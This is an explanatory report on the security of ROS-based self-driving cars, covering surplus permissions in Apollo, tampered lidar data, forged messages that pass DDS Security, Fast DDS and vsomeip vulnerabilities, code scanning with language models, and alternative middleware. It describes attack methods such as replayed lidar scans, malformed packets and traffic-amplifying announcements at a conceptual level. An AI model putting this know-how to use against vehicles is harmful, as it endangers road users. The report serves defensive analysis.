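Hong and colleagues wrote a tool that follows each field through a module's source code, along every path the program might take and for every order in which messages might arrive. If the module might use or change the field on any path, the tool treats the right to do so as necessary. They chose this cautious rule because removing a right that a module needs could break the driving software.

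The tool found 581 surplus rights in Apollo 5.0. Modules never used 520 of the 749 fields they received (69%), and they copied 61 of the 203 fields they published (30%) without changing them. To check the results, Hong and colleagues ran the modules on messages recorded during Baidu's test drives and on altered versions of them, then inspected the remaining code by hand. They found three surplus rights that the tool had missed and no false positives.

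Apollo's developers confirmed the findings. They said the surplus probably came from a deliberately generous message format, which was meant to encourage outside contributions.

Most of these rights are harmless, but Hong and colleagues single out nine with serious implications. Two of them led to collisions in Apollo's simulator:

- A node in the satellite-positioning driver was supposed to copy the car's position into another message. Malicious code changed the copy for about five seconds. Perception then placed the vehicle ahead in a different lane, and the car drove into it.
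- A node in the lidar driver was supposed to pass on the dimensions of each point cloud unchanged. With false dimensions, perception discarded the points and the car hit an obstacle it could no longer detect.

A third attack only read data. It took the vehicle identification number from a message that the satellite-positioning driver received but didn't need.

Apollo 5.0 runs on Cyber RT, so these excess permissions are not unique to ROS. Hong and colleagues also found them in an older version of Autoware that ran on ROS 1. One of its nodes passed steering and brake commands towards the vehicle. The node only copied the values, but malicious code in it could have changed them.

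### What finer permissions cost

AVGuardian removes the surplus rights without changing the driving modules. Before a publisher sends a message, it clears the fields that the receiver doesn't use. If a later module should only copy a field, the original publisher signs it, and the final receiver checks the signature. If the check fails, the receiver fetches the value from the original publisher.

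Hong and colleagues built this into Indigo, the ROS 1 release that early versions of Apollo used. The average delay between a localisation message and the resulting control command rose from 110 to 118 milliseconds, with a worst case of 138. A car at 50 km/h travels 11 centimetres in the extra 8 milliseconds. Signing accounted for 72% of the overhead, and the tests used fairly short 1,024-bit keys, so stronger keys would add more overhead.

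The system also rejects signed fields that are too old, to stop an attacker from replaying them. In the hardest test, the attacker replayed the most recent message. Time limits that caught 99% of these replays also rejected up to 5.5% of genuine messages, depending on the topic. At 5.5%, a topic with 100 messages a second would have five or six false alarms every second. The attack that moved the vehicle ahead into another lane was much easier to catch because it needed data at least four seconds old, and the system detected it with no false alarms.

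AVGuardian would not help against the malicious perception node, because a perception node has to be able to write the list of objects. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they don't consider a node that withholds its messages. Some of the same researchers later worked on *AVMaestro* (Zhang, Singapuram and colleagues, 2022), a central system for enforcing such policies. The paper argues that existing defences are too narrow and too closely tied to particular platforms.

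### Altered lidar data

False data can also enter before any node reads it. In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who can alter a lidar's data on its way to the driving computer but controls no program on that computer. The attacker knows the sensor's data format but not where the sensor sits on the car. The altered scans must have a normal number of points and arrive at the normal times, or simple checks would expose them.

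They tested two of these attacks on Apollo 7.0 in a simulator, with software that combined camera and lidar data. In one, a false object made the car brake hard. In the other, they replayed recent scans in reverse order, and the car crashed into a stationary vehicle that it would otherwise have stopped behind. The lidar driver in a ROS car would publish such scans as if they were genuine.

The camera gave little protection because the software relied on lidar for distance. In one program that combines the two sensors, half-metre errors in the lidar's detections made tracking much worse, while 100-pixel errors in the camera's detections barely affected it.

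Hallyburton and colleagues proposed two defences that compare the sensors more carefully. The first changes how the software decides whether an object is real. A tracker normally keeps a score for each object:

score = ln(probability that it is real ÷ probability that it is false)

A matching detection raises the score. When a sensor fails to detect the object, the score changes by ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the sensor would detect the object if it were real.

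Suppose each lidar match adds 3 points to an object's score and the camera should detect a real object 90% of the time. Each camera miss then changes the score by ln(0.1), or about −2.3 points. A phantom that appears only in the lidar data still gains 0.7 points per frame, so the tracker eventually accepts it as real. The new monitor keeps a separate score for each sensor. The gap between the two scores grows by 5.3 points per frame, and the monitor rejects the object when the gap passes a limit, which happens soon.

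This monitor reduced the success rate of false-object attacks to under 20%. It can fail when the attacker moves a real object's points closer or farther away along the camera's line of sight, because the object stays in the same place in the image. The second defence therefore also estimates distance from the camera image, tracks objects separately with each sensor and compares the results. In tests on 171 recorded scenes, it reduced safety-critical incidents to under 5% across all the attacks.

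When the sensors disagree about an object, both defences take this as evidence that the object is false and remove it. If an attacker erases a real pedestrian from the lidar data, the defence may discard the camera's correct detection. Hallyburton and colleagues found that missed objects remained a problem under attack, and that the second defence lost track of somewhat more real objects even when there was no attack.

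Other checks look for objects that behave implausibly over time. Curran and colleagues describe PercepGuard, which tests whether an object moves like others of its type, and 3D-TC2, which compares new detections with predicted positions. They also describe attacks designed to mislead trackers. They warn that researchers often test defences too lightly and rarely measure how an attack affects the car's driving.

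These checks would not help if they ran inside the compromised perception node. A check in the planning node could flag a pedestrian who suddenly appears in the middle of the road, but it would have nothing to flag if the perception node never reported the pedestrian.

### False data with valid security

Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, showed on a real robot arm that DDS Security authenticates and encrypts messages as usual even when malicious code has falsified them just before they reach DDS. They assumed that the robot's owner had installed a package or container with the code hidden inside. The code ran with ordinary user rights and without stolen keys, and it changed the messages by making the robot's program load an extra library.

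The attack succeeded in all 100 runs with SROS 2 turned on and in all 100 without it. The attacker controlled the arm while the operator's screen showed it doing its normal task. The delay stayed below 3 milliseconds, and no messages were lost.

Shen and colleagues then tested whether four kinds of check could detect the false joint data. They compared raw simulator data with an improved forgery that also imitated a real arm's small vibrations and friction.

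| What the check looked for | Raw simulator data caught | Improved forgery caught |
|---|---|---|
| Values outside the normal range | 3% | 2% |
| Speed that doesn't match the change in position | 89% | 0% |
| Joints that don't vibrate together as in a real arm | 95% | 5% |
| Unusual patterns over time | 87% | 13% |

Three of the checks worked well against the simple forgery, but none reliably caught the better one. The paper gives no false-alarm rates, so even the good results don't show that the checks would be practical.

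A busy street is harder to forge than the movement of seven joints. Shen and colleagues forged only single camera images because they considered live video from several cameras impractical. But an attacker inside the example car's perception node would only need to delete one entry from the list of objects, not forge a whole street.

They recommend that a secure chip at the sensor sign and number each measurement so that later software can't change or replay it. In the example car, this would protect point clouds and images on their way to perception, but not the list of objects, because perception calculates that list and no sensor measures it.

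### Intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system monitors a network or computer for signs of an attack. In *Securing Swarms*, Boone and Afghah (2025) trained one on labelled attacks against an industrial water tank, then adapted it to unlabelled ROS 2 data from the ROSpace dataset. It detected 95% of the attack samples, and 89% of its alarms were correct.

These numbers are weak evidence of how the methods would perform in a car, because most of the samples seem to be attacks. One of the simpler methods in the comparison caught every attack, and its accuracy and precision (the share of alarms that were correct) were both 94.7%. A program that raised an alarm for every sample would get the same scores if 94.7% of the samples were attacks.

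Attacks on a car would be rare, so the rate of false alarms in normal driving matters more. Boone and Afghah cite another detector, CPS-GUARD, with a false alarm rate as low as 0.9% on ordinary network data. At that rate, a car that ran the check once a second would get about 32 false alarms an hour, and it couldn't safely stop for each one.

The attacks in ROSpace are scans, message floods and node crashes, which all change the system's traffic or state. A compromised perception node could instead send the usual number of messages at the usual times and change only their content.

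*Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026) says that earlier work on detecting network intrusions used only offline simulations or fixed networks. It tests a combined defence on a working ROS 2 fleet, using network traffic, packet timing and a security chip that checks each robot's software at start-up. The start-up check can expose altered software but may miss code that takes over a node later.

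### Isolating the nodes

Isolation makes it harder for an attacker to get from one node to another. Separate processes and user accounts, for example, protect the control node's memory and private key. The research car in *Bridging the Gap between Open Source Software and Vehicle Hardware* (2019) goes further and runs its real-time control on a separate computer, so an attacker would usually need a second vulnerability to take over both computers.

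Engineers can also restrict which data passes between programs. *Privaros* (2020), a system for delivery drones, can let a program read a camera's status but not its images, even when both are published on the same topic. It was tested against a malicious program that SROS could not confine.

These measures can keep an attacker who compromises one node from compromising others. But the perception node still has to send detected objects to the planning node, so isolation doesn't stop a compromised perception node from sending false ones.

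### Independent brakes and a gateway

A second braking system could stop the car for a pedestrian whom a compromised perception node left out of its list of objects, but it would need its own sensor, computer and connection to the brakes. Autoware's automatic emergency brake is part of the same stack, so it is not independent in this way. If it relied on perception's list, it would miss the same pedestrian, but if it read the lidar point cloud directly, it would still detect the pedestrian unless the attacker also controlled the lidar driver.

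An emergency brake can't help when the false data makes the car brake for nothing, since all it can do is brake more.

A controller outside ROS can also react when messages stop. On the race car in *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (2025), the software had to keep sending a counter to the car's low-level controller. When ROS froze, the counter arrived late, the throttle dropped to zero and the brakes went to maximum. This safeguard protects against a node that crashes or withholds its messages, although full braking could be dangerous in traffic. False commands that arrive on time wouldn't trigger the braking.

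The last place to stop a false command is a gateway between the driving computer and the CAN bus. It could reject any command outside fixed limits, such as a sharp turn at high speed. It should run on separate hardware, because a gateway running as a ROS node would be another node an attacker could compromise. Cars already have controllers outside the driving software. *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022) describes one in Apollo's design that handles power steering and anti-lock braking.

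A simple formula shows how much such a limit could do. A car's sideways acceleration is roughly

*a* = *v*² × tan(*δ*) ÷ *L*

where *v* is its speed, *δ* the angle of the front wheels and *L* the distance between the axles. Suppose the example car has 2.8 metres between its axles and the gateway allows at most 4 m/s² sideways. At 50 km/h, it would reject any wheel angle above about 3.3 degrees, which would prevent a violent swerve.

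A steering angle of 0.8 degrees would produce only 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which is normal in driving, so the gateway would have to allow it. After two seconds the car would be 2 metres to one side, possibly in the oncoming lane. The gateway would also accept a command to continue straight ahead at 50 km/h, even if a pedestrian was in the way.

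## Flaws in the code that ROS-based vehicles share

An attacker who finds a flaw in a node's code may be able to take over the node without stealing a key. Much of that code is the same in every vehicle that uses ROS, so a flaw in one car may also exist in many others. The most serious recent flaws are in DDS, where a single malformed packet can sometimes crash a program before DDS checks who sent the packet.

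### What one car inherits

A team that builds a car on Autoware also depends on several other groups of developers:

| Layer | Example | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| DDS product | Fast DDS | the company eProsima |
| ROS core | communication code, recording tool | the ROS project |
| Community packages | lidar drivers, the Nav2 navigation software | companies and volunteers |
| Driving stack | Autoware | the Autoware Foundation and its members |
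| Other libraries | code for images, files and web pages | many separate projects |

Two Autoware cars can have different flaws, because their builders may have installed different versions of each layer.

Reports about such code often confuse weaknesses with vulnerabilities. A weakness is a type of mistake, such as copying data without checking its length, while a vulnerability is a particular mistake that an attacker can exploit. A line of code that a scanning tool flags as a weakness may not be a vulnerability, because an attacker may have no way to reach it or the tool may be wrong.

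Many reported vulnerabilities get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue, and a severity score out of 10. The CVE number makes a flaw easier to track, but it doesn't prove that the flaw exists.

### Reading a packet before checking it

DDS Security can't reject a message until the DDS software has read enough of it to find out who sent it. When a packet reaches the example car's control node with DDS Security turned on, the software goes through roughly these steps:

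1. It receives the packet as a string of bytes.
2. It works out where each part begins and how long it is (parsing).
3. It reserves memory for the parts and copies them there.
4. It checks the sender's identity and permissions.
5. It passes the data to the node.

If the packet gives a false length and the parser doesn't check it, step 3 can write past the end of the reserved memory or use up all the computer's memory. The damage happens before step 4, so the attacker doesn't need a certificate.

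All six DDS products that Maggi and colleagues tested are written in C or C++, languages that don't automatically stop a program from writing past the end of a block of memory. This error usually crashes the program. In the worst case, an attacker can use it to overwrite part of the program's memory and run code inside the node. Code running inside the control node could use that node's private key and its permission to publish control commands.

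INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62603* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Fast DDS. Participants use a special type of message to prove their identities and exchange keys. When one arrives, Fast DDS unpacks the whole message before checking whether it is legitimate, so a malformed message can make the program run out of memory and stop. The receiver has to read some of the message to get the sender's identity and the message number, but Fast DDS could have read a short header first. eProsima has fixed the flaw.

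### The 13 DDS flaws of 2021

Maggi and colleagues found most of their 13 vulnerabilities by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists the affected products and the fixes in its advisory *Multiple Data Distribution Service (DDS) Implementations (Update A)* (2021).

| Product | Flaws | Main consequences | Fixed in |
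|---|---|---|---|
| Fast DDS | 1 | flood of traffic | 2.4.0 |
| Cyclone DDS | 2 | memory corruption through a configuration file | 0.8.0 |
| OpenDDS | 3 | flood of traffic, crash | 3.18.1 |
| Connext DDS | 4 | flood of traffic, crash, running code through a configuration file | vendor's patches |
| CoreDX DDS | 1 | flood of traffic | 5.9.1 |
| GurumDDS | 2 | crash, possibly running code | no fix |

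Four of the 13 flaws are the same problem in the DDS standard, which appears in different products. During discovery, a participant must reply to the address in an announcement, but the standard doesn't require it to check that the address is real. An intruder in the example car could send announcements that give the vehicle interface's address, and the other participants would send their replies there. In tests, Fast DDS sent about 10 times as much traffic as it received, and CoreDX sent about 33 times as much.

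Some attacks on the open internet multiply traffic more than 10,000 times, but a car's internal network has less spare capacity. The vendors' updates only reduce the problem, and Maggi and colleagues think fully solving it would require changing the standard. They add that DDS Security doesn't protect these announcements, although the maker of Connext told CISA that customers could use its secure edition to limit the flooding.

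Another five flaws involve malformed packets of the kind described above. The last four are in the code that reads configuration files, so an attacker must first get an altered file onto the computer. That makes them more useful against a developer's machine than against a car in traffic.

Maggi and colleagues write that all 13 flaws affect ROS 2, which is true only in the sense that ROS 2 can run on the affected products. A car that used Fast DDS had only one of the flaws, the one involving a flood of traffic. Cabral Berenfus (2021) adds in *Security vulnerabilities on the Data Distribution Service (DDS)* that DDS mainly attracts attackers already inside the local network.

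CISA knew of no public exploits for these flaws. It gave a severity score of 6.6 to two of the packet flaws, in GurumDDS and Connext, assuming that the attacker already had access to the computer. Maggi and colleagues, who discovered the flaws, gave both 8.6 because the malformed packet can arrive over the network. The higher score seems better justified.

### Fast DDS in 2026

The flaws that became public in 2026 are more serious for a ROS 2 car, because they are in Fast DDS, the default DDS product. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62799* (2026) describes the worst of them. DDS splits large messages, such as camera images, into fragments. Before reassembling them, Fast DDS rounded a memory position up to a multiple of four bytes, which could put the position past the end of the reserved space. A single malformed packet from an unauthenticated sender would crash the program and might let the attacker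 run code. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-62799*, from Croatia's computer emergency team, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8.

Other Fast DDS flaws published this year could have these effects:

- **Running out of memory:** According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64438* (2026), a tiny packet can announce an enormous gap in the numbering of messages. The receiver records every missing number until its memory is full.
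- **Leaking memory:** Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-22590* (2026) describes a packet that claims to carry more data than it does, so Fast DDS reads beyond it into other parts of the program's memory. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-22590* gives this flaw a score of 9.1 and listed no known attacks as of October.
- **Crashing other participants:** DDS lets a subscriber ask for only some of a topic's messages by sending a filter. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-22591* reports that any participant could crash others with one discovery message containing a filter with too many nested levels.

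Some flaws affect only systems with DDS Security turned on. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Fast DDS* lists nine flaws, including at least two of this kind. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62601* covers a similar error in the code that reads identity and permission data. Turning on DDS Security adds code that has to process data from unknown senders, and that code can contain mistakes too. It is still worth turning on, because these flaws let an intruder stop a program, whereas without DDS Security the intruder can publish control commands.

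Severity scores are a poor guide to how these flaws affect a car. INCIBE gives the flaw in the identity messages 7.5 under version 3 of the scoring system and 1.7 under version 4. Neither score accounts for whether the flaw stops the data logger or the control node.

### Flaws in ROS and its packages

A flaw in the ROS 1 recording tool became public in July 2025, almost seven weeks after support ended. The tool lets engineers select messages from a recording by writing a rule, which it runs as program code. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-3753* (2025), an attacker can use this to run arbitrary code, but needs local access and some action by a user.

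Debian's *CVE-2025-3753* calls the security impact "negligible" and lists no fix. Debian has a point, because someone who can type the rule can usually run programs on that computer anyway. The flaw would matter more on a shared website that passed strangers' rules to the tool.

Community packages can have their own network flaws. Vulners' *PT-2026-7903* describes one in Nav2's localisation code. In versions before 1.3.11, an unauthenticated attacker on the same DDS network could make the code write outside its reserved memory. Autoware has its own localisation software, so a car that uses only Autoware's would not have this flaw.

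### Reports that the maintainers disputed

In April 2024, Mark Esler of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, used a public security mailing list to challenge 83 CVE entries about ROS, all of which credited Yash Patel and Parag Rughani as the discoverers. Esler objected that the descriptions were vague and came with no evidence. One entry described a danger in using Python 3 with ROS Kinetic, a release that supports only Python 2. Some entries said the ROS 2 developers would release a security update, but the developers told Esler that nobody had contacted them.

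In *83 bogus CVEs assigned to Robot Operating System (ROS)*, Patel (2024) replied that he and Rughani had attacked real robots in a laboratory and had left out details because their papers were awaiting publication. He promised proofs of concept and offered to have the entries withdrawn if doubts remained.

At least one entry, *CVE-2024-30662*, was later rejected because, according to NVD, further investigation found no reasonable evidence of a vulnerability. The original entry presented the plain-text messages of ROS Melodic, a release of ROS 1, as a new discovery, although they are a well-known part of the design. Anyone who judged ROS by its number of CVE entries in the spring of 2024 would have included 83 that its developers considered probably baseless.

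### Scanning three driving stacks

*Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) scanned Apollo, openpilot and Autoware Core, one part of Autoware. It used three tools that search source code for suspicious patterns without running it: Flawfinder for C and C++, Bandit for Python and Semgrep for both. It also checked third-party libraries for known vulnerabilities, using Semgrep and a second method that first lists all of a program's components in a software bill of materials (SBOM).

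| | Apollo | openpilot | Autoware Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawfinder and Bandit findings | 725 | 1,489 | 35 |
| Semgrep findings in the code | 71 | 57 | 7 |
| Libraries that Semgrep checked | 1,515 | 314 | 0 |
| Semgrep findings in libraries | 91 | 1 | 0 |

Semgrep didn't check any of Autoware Core's libraries, so it found no vulnerabilities in them, and they appear to be the safest. ROS packages declare their dependencies in their own format, which the scanner probably doesn't read. The second method also found nothing, and the study suggests that the libraries may be up to date. That conclusion is too generous, given that Semgrep scanned none of them.

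Of the 91 library findings in Apollo, Semgrep rated 15 critical, 37 high, 29 medium and 10 low. The second method found 84 known vulnerabilities, 10 of them critical, among 1,532 components. But the study's critical examples, ejs and loader-utils, are JavaScript packages, which developers mostly use for web pages, so they may belong to Apollo's browser display rather than the code that steers the car. Semgrep also reported that Apollo didn't use some of the affected libraries.

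Six of the seven Semgrep findings in Autoware Core's own code were high-severity. Four were possible command injections, in which text from outside ends up in a command that the computer runs. Nobody tested whether an attacker could supply that text.

These totals don't show which of the three projects is safest, because Autoware Core is much smaller than Apollo and the tools raise false alarms. The study's table also mistakenly lists 1,179 vulnerable Python files in openpilot, when the study analysed only 481. The larger number must refer to findings. Haque, Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that their tools can't detect problems that appear only while the software runs.

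### Looking for weaknesses with language models

General-purpose scanners also miss mistakes that matter only in a vehicle. LLMSec-AV, a September 2026 study by Haque and colleagues, gives the example of a steering limit. Some calculations produce a special value called "not a number" (NaN), which ROS allows in number fields. A program might check whether a steering angle is above the maximum and then whether it is below the minimum. Any such comparison with NaN is false, so NaN passes both checks and reaches the steering. Each line of code is valid, so a scanner that doesn't track where the value goes is unlikely to flag the mistake.

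They sorted such mistakes into 18 classes, seven specific to self-driving. The others include two parts of a program using the car's position at the same time, and a node acting on old data because it never checks a message's age. They judged that ordinary scanning rules can't properly express six of the 18.

The study then tested whether language models could find weaknesses in Autoware. It divided the C++ code into 4,673 functions and gave 161 of them to two open models small enough to run on one graphics card. It compared their reports with 46 places in the code that Autoware's developers had corrected since the tested version. A report counted as a match if it was within 10 lines of one of those places.

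The best setup found 35 of the 46, or 76%. Of four conventional scanners, three found none, and the fourth found one while raising 1,301 alerts. Part of the models' success came from flagging so much code. Placing the same number of flags at random within the functions the best setup flagged would have matched about 38%. The rest seems to come from skill at locating flaws within those functions. The same model found 70% without the list of 18 classes, so the list contributed little to finding flaws and mainly helped the models label them.

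Only about 15% of the best setup's 351 reports were near a known weakness. The others could be false alarms or mistakes that nobody has fixed yet. To find out, Haque and colleagues had a model write a small test program for each of 187 reports. Each program was supposed to make the reported function fail by feeding it hostile values, but none of them confirmed a report. Of the programs, 173 didn't compile, mostly because they used ROS message types and functions incorrectly. One compiled too late to run, and the other 13 ran for 15 minutes each without finding a fault.

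LLMSec-AV has not shown that Autoware contains any new exploitable vulnerabilities. It hasn't shown that the code is safe either, since most of the tests never ran. The 76% is not an estimate for Autoware as a whole, because Haque and colleagues added 41 of the 161 functions for their known problems.

Garcia and colleagues studied bugs in the self-driving software Apollo and Autoware in 2020, and Haque and colleagues cite that study as evidence of recurring errors in calculations, input checks and error handling. Such a bug can cause a crash on the road without any attacker, but it becomes a vulnerability only if someone can trigger it on purpose.

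### Does sharing code make cars safer?

The case against shared code is that an attacker can study one free copy and use what they learn on many vehicles. Maggi and colleagues also warn that DDS is embedded so deeply in other products that companies lose track of it. They found that one DDS developer had left the system that builds its software open to the internet with default passwords. An intruder could have hidden malicious code in the product and waited for customers to install it. The developer never answered their warnings, though someone secured the system a few months later.

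Defenders of shared code reply that one fix can also protect every vehicle, and that outsiders can look for mistakes before attackers do. The 2021 research supports them. By that November, all three open-source DDS products in the study had joined OSS-Fuzz, a continuous fuzzing service. The closed-source GurumDDS had no fix, and its maker did not respond to CISA. But the maker of CoreDX, also closed-source, did release a fix, so a responsive vendor may matter more than open code. Fast DDS, which is open-source, still had its 9.8-rated flaw after four years of continuous fuzzing.

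A fix to shared code helps only if it reaches the car. eProsima had fixed CVE-2025-62799 by the time the record came out on 3 February 2026. In March, Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-62799* (2026) still listed its Fast DDS packages as needing evaluation. In April, Debian's *CVE-2025-62799* still listed every Debian release as vulnerable and described the flaw as a "minor issue". By July, Debian had not fixed a later flaw either, according to its *CVE-2026-45096*. ROS 2 users normally get Fast DDS from the ROS project's own packages, so these delays mainly affect people who install Debian's or Ubuntu's packages.

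It can also be hard to tell whether a car needs the fix. Humble and Jazzy, the ROS 2 releases in Autoware 2.0's images, use the 2.6 and 2.14 series of Fast DDS, respectively. INCIBE's list of vulnerable versions for CVE-2025-62601 leaves out 2.14. A later version of a closely related record, which the security company Intruder reproduces, lists 2.14 versions before 2.14.6 as vulnerable. An operator who relied on INCIBE's list could have concluded that a Jazzy car was safe.

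Even when a corrected package exists, the operator has to test it with the rest of the driving software and install it on every vehicle. Nobody seems to have published how long this takes for ROS-based cars.

Cars that still run ROS 1 get the disadvantages of shared code with few of the benefits. Attackers can read the code, but the ROS project has archived the main repository and no longer accepts changes. According to the project's end-of-life page, users who find a flaw have few options besides correcting it and rebuilding the software themselves. They can also pay for support. Canonical's *ROS Noetic is EOL* advertises continued security updates for Noetic and several older releases, and Ubuntu lists corrected versions of the ROS 1 recording tool for three of those releases. The danger is real, although Canonical has an interest in stressing it because it sells this service.

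Private forks are also a problem because a company that has modified its own copy of ROS or DDS must notice each public fix, adapt it and test it again. Until it does, attackers can use the public fix to look for the same flaw in the company's copy. Apex.AI does this work for its paying customers, but a small team with its own fork may have nobody assigned to it.

An old copy can lack flaws that newer versions have, though. Debian's *CVE-2026-53589* describes one that first appeared in Fast DDS 3.2.

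On balance, shared code is probably safer for an operator who tracks every component and can update the whole fleet quickly. For a research car that nobody has updated since its project ended, each published fix mostly helps attackers.

### Who has to fix a flaw

UN Regulation 155 makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for a vehicle's cybersecurity. To get a new type of vehicle approved, the manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management system, a set of processes for handling risks throughout the vehicle's life. The manufacturer must manage risks from its suppliers, watch for new attacks and vulnerabilities, deal with them in a "reasonable timeframe", and report to the approval authority at least once a year. If a flaw in Fast DDS endangers an approved car, the manufacturer is therefore responsible for dealing with it, even though eProsima wrote the code and released it for free. The regulation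 applies only in countries that have adopted it, and the United States has not.

ISO/SAE 21434 is a standard, so it binds a company only through a contract or a law that refers to it. It describes how to analyse threats and handle vulnerabilities from the first design until after production, and carmakers use it to show that they meet Regulation 155. Haque, Erfan and colleagues note that neither document fully covers the software supply chain. They recommend that companies also keep an SBOM for each vehicle. With one, an operator could at least identify which cars contain a vulnerable version of Fast DDS.

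The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has stricter deadlines, but it exempts vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules. It applies to most other products with software, including many robots. Since 11 September 2026, their manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product. Most other duties, including providing security updates, start on 11 December 2027.

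Volunteers who publish open-source software without any commercial activity have no duties under the act. Organisations that support open-source software for commercial use, which the act calls stewards, have lighter duties than manufacturers. They need a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face fines. The foundation behind ROS may count as a steward. A company like eProsima, which sells services around its free software, could count as a manufacturer, depending on how it earns money.

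The act could still help cars indirectly. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. For example, a delivery robot company that fixes a flaw in Fast DDS would have to send the fix to eProsima, which could then include it in the version that carmakers use.

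## Whether other vehicle middleware is safer

Nobody has shown that a self-driving car would be harder to attack on another general-purpose middleware than on ROS 2 with its security turned on. Like ROS 2 with its security off, Baidu's Cyber RT, Zenoh and the car industry's SOME/IP protocol let programs join without proving who they are, unless engineers add a check. It is unclear whether a ready-made check exists for Cyber RT.

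### Which risks belong to ROS

If the engineers of the example car replaced ROS 2 but kept the same eight programs, malicious code in the perception program could still leave the pedestrian out of its output, and a mistake in the new middleware could still let a stranger crash a program with a malformed packet. These risks come from dividing the driving among connected programs, whichever middleware connects them.

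Other risks come from ROS itself, such as its open parameter services and the shared /tf topic. A team that left ROS could avoid both, but it would still want to record and replay drives, and would probably build tools for this that are as useful to an intruder as ROS's are.

The main options compare as follows:

| | Who can join by default | Authentication | What sets write rights | Open code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
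| ROS 2 over DDS | any program that follows the protocol | optional, off by default | signed permission files | yes, though some DDS products are closed |
| ROS 2 over Zenoh | any program that can connect to a router or another program | optional, off by default | rules in Zenoh's configuration files | yes |
| Cyber RT | any program on the same network with matching settings | none in the standard set-up | nothing by default | yes |
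| AUTOSAR Adaptive with SOME/IP | depends on the carmaker's configuration; SOME/IP itself checks no identities | optional, added by the carmaker | the configuration of each application | needs a licence, though some SOME/IP code is open |

### Cyber RT

How Cyber RT sends a message depends on where the sender and receiver run. According to Apollo's FAQ, it defaults to passing data directly in memory within a process, using shared memory between processes on the same computer, and using RTPS between computers. Developers can change this, for example by using RTPS for everything.

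Suppose the example car ran Cyber RT, with the vehicle interface on one computer and the other seven programs on another. The lidar driver would put each point cloud in shared memory, where perception would read it. The control command would travel over the cable by RTPS. An intruder listening on the cable could capture the command but not the point clouds.

Cyber RT's use of shared memory provides only weak protection. If an intruder's laptop joined the system and subscribed to the point clouds, Cyber RT would by default send them over RTPS, as it would to any other computer. Malicious code on the same computer could also access the shared memory unless Linux's file and user permissions prevented it.

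Baidu replaced ROS 1 in Apollo with Cyber RT, which uses RTPS, so Apollo moved to the same family of protocols as ROS 2. Apollo's RTPS code also came from eProsima, the company that develops Fast DDS. A flaw in Fast DDS may therefore also exist in an Apollo car, depending on which version of the code the car contains.

Engineers following Apollo's instructions connect two computers by putting both on the same segment of a local network, then entering each computer's address in a settings file. The instructions don't require keys, certificates or passwords, so a computer set up this way joins without proving its identity. They date from Cyber RT's early days, and Baidu may protect its own robotaxis in ways it hasn't published. RTPS can carry DDS Security, but a team would have to build that into Cyber RT.

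On this evidence, it would be a mistake for a team to move from ROS 2 to Cyber RT for security. The team would lose documented protections and the tools for setting them up, and it would still have surplus access rights, which Hong and colleagues found in large numbers in Apollo 5.0.

### AUTOSAR Adaptive and SOME/IP

AUTOSAR Adaptive is a stronger candidate because carmakers and their suppliers designed it for production vehicles. It mainly uses SOME/IP (Scalable service-Oriented Middleware over IP), which organises communication around numbered services. A service number identifies what a program offers, such as lidar data, and an instance number distinguishes copies of the same service, such as one for the front lidar and one for the rear.

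Iwakami, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOSAR AP and ROS 2 Collaboration Framework*, describe how two programs find each other:

1. The sending program announces its service with an "offer" message.
2. The receiving program asks for the service it needs with a "find" message.
3. If the numbers match, the receiver subscribes.
4. The sender starts sending data.

DDS middleware matches nodes with each other, and a node needn't know who its partners are, whereas a SOME/IP program checks whether it has a receiver. This makes SOME/IP connections more explicit, but none of the four steps verifies who sent an offer or a subscription.

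An intruder on the example car's network could therefore offer the objects service under the same numbers as the perception program, and the planning program might subscribe to the wrong one. An intruder could also forge the SOME/IP message that withdraws an offer, making a working service seem to have stopped. The protocol doesn't encrypt data, so an intruder could read any message that reached the laptop.

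AUTOSAR provides protection outside the SOME/IP protocol itself. Its specifications let a carmaker run SOME/IP over TLS, the encryption that secures websites, or over IPsec, which protects all traffic between two computers. Another option, SecOC, attaches a short code to each message so that the receiver can detect forgeries. Each application's configuration also lists the services it may offer or use.

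These measures could stop the false offer only if the carmaker has chosen and configured them. A company that needs approval under UN Regulation 155 has more reason to do so than a university laboratory, but outsiders usually can't tell whether it has. A car that "runs AUTOSAR" may have strong protection between its programs or very little.

AUTOSAR's specifications also include DDS as an alternative to SOME/IP. According to Iwakami and colleagues, most of the DDS specification is still in draft, and products support it only partially. If support improves, more AUTOSAR cars could use the same protocol as ROS 2 and possibly have the same flaws.

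### A 16-byte message

SOME/IP software has the same kinds of coding errors as DDS software. One of the best-known open-source versions is vsomeip, which the car industry alliance COVESA maintains. TrustList's *vsomeip flaw lets one 16-byte message crash car middleware* summarises a note on CVE-2026-91141 from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports. A 16-byte message sent over TCP can make vsomeip run out of memory.

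A SOME/IP header with no data after it is 16 bytes long, and one of its fields gives the length of the message. vsomeip most likely reserved memory for whatever length was in that field before any data had arrived. Fast DDS had similar flaws this year.

An attacker would need to connect to a program that uses vsomeip. A laptop on the car's internal network might be enough, but an attacker on the internet would first need a way into that network. If the vehicle interface crashed, the car would stop receiving control commands. That is less dangerous than receiving a false command, provided the brakes respond safely when commands stop.

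The flaw affects version 3.7.3 and earlier. COVESA fixed it in version 3.7.4, released in July 2026. TrustList points out that the remaining risk is in control units whose makers never adopted the new version. Not every AUTOSAR car is affected, because suppliers can use their own SOME/IP code.

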